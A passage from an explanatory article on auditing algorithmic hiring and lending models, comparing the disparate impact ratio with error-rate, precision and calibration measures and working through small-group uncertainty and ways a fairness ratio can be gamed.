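The version with equal error rates has a disparate impact ratio of 0.78. The version with equal selection rates has a ratio of 1, but to get there it preselects the young more than twice as often as the experienced among people who would not repay. Bargh and colleagues call this favouritism towards the young, but it may not benefit those who end up with mortgages they can't afford.

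They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on equal selection rates. In Dutch practice, that step is often missing. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework that it asks organisations to follow when they use profiling, in which they compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. This is another way of comparing selection rates, as in the Maryland schools case.

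Precision conflicts with equal error rates too. If group B had A's error rates, 73% of its selected members would be qualified, against 82% in group A. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017 proved general versions of this result. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and calculate how much unfairness there is to share out. For a yes/no decision, their result is roughly

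weighted gaps in error rates + weighted gaps in what a decision means = model's inaccuracy × difference in group B's share of the qualified and of the unqualified

"What a decision means" covers precision and its counterpart for rejections, the share of rejected people who were qualified. In the audit, gaps in error rates account for about 44% of the total unfairness, and gaps in what a decision means account for the other 56%. A developer who changes the model without changing its accuracy, as Elzayn and Goldin define it, can only shift unfairness between these two parts. When they applied methods from Fairlearn and AIF360 to the COMPAS data, reducing one gap tended to widen another, and the total grew because the models became less accurate.

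The identity is less useful for a group as small as B. Its weights depend on how many people from both groups are present, so even large gaps for 40 people add little to the total. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel. The sum does not include selection rates. Better accuracy shrinks the total, and a perfect model brings it to zero, but with these base rates that model's disparate impact ratio is still 0.71.

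### When the labels are biased

We can conclude that the ratio was a false alarm and that most of the gap has an innocent explanation only if we trust the panel.

Suppose the panel underrated group B and marked 4 qualified members as unqualified, and the model, having learned from similar judgements, rejected all 4. Then 14 of the 40 were really qualified, or 35%, the same as in group A. The model selected 6 of the 14, a true positive rate of 43%. The gap with group A is now 27 points instead of 10, and a difference in base rates no longer explains any of the shortfall. The disparate impact ratio is 0.67 in either case.

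The best argument for keeping the ratio is that, as Raghavan and Kim note, selection-rate comparisons don't use labels and so can't inherit any bias in them. A model that reproduced a company's past discrimination could have equal error rates across groups and a very low ratio. Raghavan and Kim describe comparisons of selection rates as aspirational because they prompt an employer to ask why outcomes differ instead of accepting existing inequities as the standard.

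Loan repayment is a more trustworthy label than a performance review because it is a matter of record rather than someone's opinion, although earlier unfairness may have affected a borrower's ability to pay. Raghavan and Kim suggest a partial check called differential prediction, which compares the best predictive model for one group with the best model for the other. If the two differ greatly, similar people may be getting different labels. They add that technical methods alone can't fully capture biased labels. Group B's 10 qualified people also don't provide enough data to build a separate model.

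Once a model is in use, the employer can estimate its precision from how the people it hires perform. But the employer never learns how the applicants it rejects would have performed, so it can't calculate a true positive rate. Error rates usually have to come from test data collected beforehand, which may not resemble later applicants, whereas selection rates can be calculated from the applicants themselves.

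### Smaller denominators

Switching to another measure doesn't solve the small-group problem. All 40 members of group B count towards its selection rate, but only 10 count towards its true positive rate and 8 towards its precision. Changing the decision for one qualified applicant moves the true positive rate by 10 percentage points and the selection rate by 2.5.

Group B would need about 60 qualified members, or 240 people in all at a base rate of 25%, for the true positive rate to have as small a standard error in percentage points as the selection rate. The true positive rate is more precise in relative terms, because high rates vary less in proportion to their size. Dividing B's true positive rate by A's gives 0.86, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.43. That interval is proportionally slightly narrower than the one for the disparate impact ratio, but still too wide to support a conclusion.

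A large disparity can go unnoticed in a group this small. If the model's underlying true positive rate for group B were 50%, 20 points below A's, the measured rate would still be 70% or higher about 17% of the time.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a test for this situation, called MATCH. It calculates how often a group of the same size would score as low as this one if it had the reference group's rates. For the selection rate, a group of 40 with an underlying rate of 30% would have 8 or fewer selections 11% of the time. For the true positive rate, if the number of qualified people stays at 10, the model would select 6 or fewer of them 35% of the time. The test treats the reference group's rates as exact, which is reasonable for a group of 1,000 people but wouldn't be for one of 50.

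The true positive rate is also undefined if nobody in the group is qualified. In a group of 40 with a base rate of 5%, the chance of that is 13%.

A few people can greatly change a comparison of error rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used a COMPAS test set of 1,235 defendants, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For one model, the largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 100 percentage points. Without those eight people, it was 30 points.

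The same problem affected his test of a remedy. He adjusted six models on COMPAS and a large census data set to make selection rates more equal. In four of them, the gap between the highest and lowest rates appeared to grow. When he left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the gap shrank in all six.

### Counting every possible table

Brzezinski and colleagues looked for properties of fairness measures that hold for any data set. They listed all 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people among the eight cells of two outcome tables, one for each group. For each distribution, they calculated six measures as differences between the groups, following Žliobaitė's advice against ratios. They then compared the results across different group sizes and shares of truly positive people.

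The differences in selection rate and accuracy were the most dependable measures. Both had a value unless one of the groups was empty. The other four measures compare true positive rates, false positive rates, precision and its counterpart for rejections. They were often undefined, and this was their most common result when one group had only two of the 56 people.

The measures also differed in how often they showed perfect parity, a difference of exactly zero. The chance of perfect parity in selection rates stayed almost constant as the share of truly positive people changed. For equal opportunity, perfect parity was more likely when few people were truly positive, because rates calculated from two or three people can take only a few values. The sizes of the two groups barely affected the chance of perfect parity on any measure.

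That last result could mislead someone who is worried about small groups. It gives the chance of an exact zero when every table is equally likely, which is far from true of real tables. Take a group of two people. The model selects both people in three of the ten possible tables, so the method gives that outcome a probability of 30%. If the underlying selection rate is 30%, the probability is 9%. The method doesn't describe sampling error, so it can't be used to argue that group size is unimportant. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that equal likelihood is a strong assumption. They chose it to avoid relying on particular data or models, and they suggest other weightings for future research.

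With only 56 people, undefined values and perfect parity are more common than in larger data sets, according to the paper. The good result for selection rates applies to the difference between them, not to the disparate impact ratio, which is also undefined when the reference group has no selections.

They checked their findings on the Adult income data. They drew subsets of 1,100 people, varying either the share of high earners or the share of women from 1% to 99% while keeping the other at 50%. For each subset, they trained and tested six kinds of model on 50 random splits. As in the count of tables, the differences in selection rates and accuracy were steadiest when the share of high earners changed, equal opportunity became erratic when high earners were rare, and precision was worse still. Changing the share of women had much less effect.

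Perfect parity in true positive rates can be worthless. When 1% of people were high earners, logistic regression failed to find any of them in most splits, so the true positive rate was zero for both men and women.

There seems to be no direct follow-up that repeats the count with more realistic probabilities. The closest is Briscoe and colleagues' work, which counts tables for a single group. They found that the selection rate was among the most uneven measures as they added people one at a time. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two studies vary different things. The selection rate is steady when the mix of qualified and unqualified people changes but jumps when the size of a small group changes, and an auditor of group B has to deal with both changes.

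### What happens when developers optimise for the ratio

Raghavan and Kim worry more about developers who build the ratio into training than about those who use it to describe a finished model. These developers have software search for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. Industrial psychologists have long checked hiring tests for unequal selection rates before using them, but a person weighed the result against other considerations. An automatic search removes that step, and the developer may never learn which alternatives the software rejected or what the chosen model relies on.

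Group B needs two more selections to pass. The ratio is the same whoever gets them:

| Group B | As measured | Two more qualified people | Two more unqualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| Precision | 75% | 80% | 60% |

Selecting two unqualified people helps none of the four qualified applicants whom the model wrongly rejected. It may also do harm later if recruiters notice that group B candidates often turn out to be unsuitable. The employer could instead reject 50 of the people it selected from group A, which would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8 but benefit nobody.

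Raghavan and Kim give the example of a model that makes random predictions. It has no value to an employer, but on average it passes any test of equal selection rates. It can still fail by chance. If each person in a group of 40 has a 30% chance of selection, the model would fail the four-fifths rule about 20% of the time.

Lowering the cut-off is another way to pass, although, as with the screening stage described earlier, it may not change whom recruiters finally hire. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would work more directly, but developers of hiring tools mostly avoid this because they fear that using someone's race or sex in the decision would itself count as discrimination.

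A company can even improve the ratio without changing the model. Suppose it adds 10 qualified members of group B to the test data, and the model selects 6 of them, its usual rate for qualified applicants. Group B now has 14 selections among 50 people, or 28%, and the ratio rises to 0.93, but future applicants will fare as before. Honest developers face a milder form of this problem, since a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

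Narla's experiments include two cases in which the ratio improved but the predictions got worse. He used a Fairlearn tool that sets a cut-off for each group after training. One model predicted which borrowers would default, so a high ratio was bad for the group in the numerator. It flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%. A lender that used those predictions would turn away many people, rich and poor, who would have repaid.

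In the other case, a model for farm business loans, an adjustment improved the disparate impact ratio between partnerships and corporations from 0.65 to 1.04. But the gap in flag rates between the most and least flagged types of business more than tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The ratio didn't reflect this because it compared only two of the types.

Equalising the rates was only part of the cause. The tool also chose its cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight, while the original models used a standard cut-off. Narla says he didn't run the comparison needed to separate the two effects. The example still shows why a ratio near 1 has to be read alongside the selection rates.

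Developers should also measure the result on people whose data was not used in the adjustment. When Narla set cut-offs using a random forest's training data, the gap between male and female students in one data set grew from 24 to 36 points on new data. With cut-offs chosen on separate data, the gap fell to under 1 point.

Developers still have reason to consider unequal selection rates. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with about the same accuracy on a task can differ widely in their disparities. Pressure to raise the ratio gives a company a reason to look for the model with the smallest disparity, and choosing that model may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

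They would keep tests of selection rates in an audit and add three checks that use the true outcomes:

- how well the model predicts overall, including precision and the true positive rate at the cut-off the employer will really use
- how well it predicts within each group
- for models that produce scores, whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group, which statisticians call calibration

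Companies should also document where their labels came from, and passing the audit should not protect them from later claims. The checks prevent most of the tricks above. The random model fails the first check, and the extra unqualified selections lower group B's precision. But the checks by group need enough people in each group to be reliable. Dividing group B into ten score bands to test calibration would leave four people in each.

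### An order for reading the figures

It is more useful to start with what the disparate impact ratio leaves out than with the ratio itself. A ratio of 0.67 looks like a final judgment, so readers who see it first have trouble considering anything else.

1. **Counts.** Find the number of people in each cell and confirm which decision counts as favourable. Group B has 8 selections, so whatever the ratio turns out to be, it will be imprecise.
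2. **Rates.** Put the selection rates and, if there are labels, the base rates side by side. Here they are 30% and 20%, and 35% and 25%.
3. **The ratio with its interval.** It is 0.67, from 0.36 to 1.25. If this is the lowest of many ratios in the audit, it is probably too low.
4. **The difference and the shortfall.** Ten points and 4 people give the size of the problem, and 2 selections would be enough to pass.
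5. **Error rates.** Read them with their own intervals, and only after finding out who produced the labels and how.

The employer then has to decide whether to act, gather more data or examine the procedure. Acting on the figures alone makes sense when the interval excludes 1 and the gap is large enough to matter. Neither a ratio of 0.67 from 8 selections nor a true positive rate from 10 people meets that standard.

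If the selection rates stayed at 30% and 20%, group B would need about 100 members before the interval excluded 1, and about 200 for an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. Gathering that much data would take two and a half to five years at 40 group B applicants a year, and the employer would probably replace the model during that time.

Examining the procedure is the practical choice here, and the small group makes it easier. The model rejected 105 qualified people in group A but only 4 in group B, and someone can read four applications in an afternoon. The employer can compare them with similar applications that the model selected, then change one detail at a time to see which changes flip the decision. If the model marked all four down for a gap in employment that has nothing to do with the job, the employer has a reason to remove that input now, regardless of the interval. It should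 also read some of the 28 rejected applications that the panel called unqualified, in case the panel was wrong.
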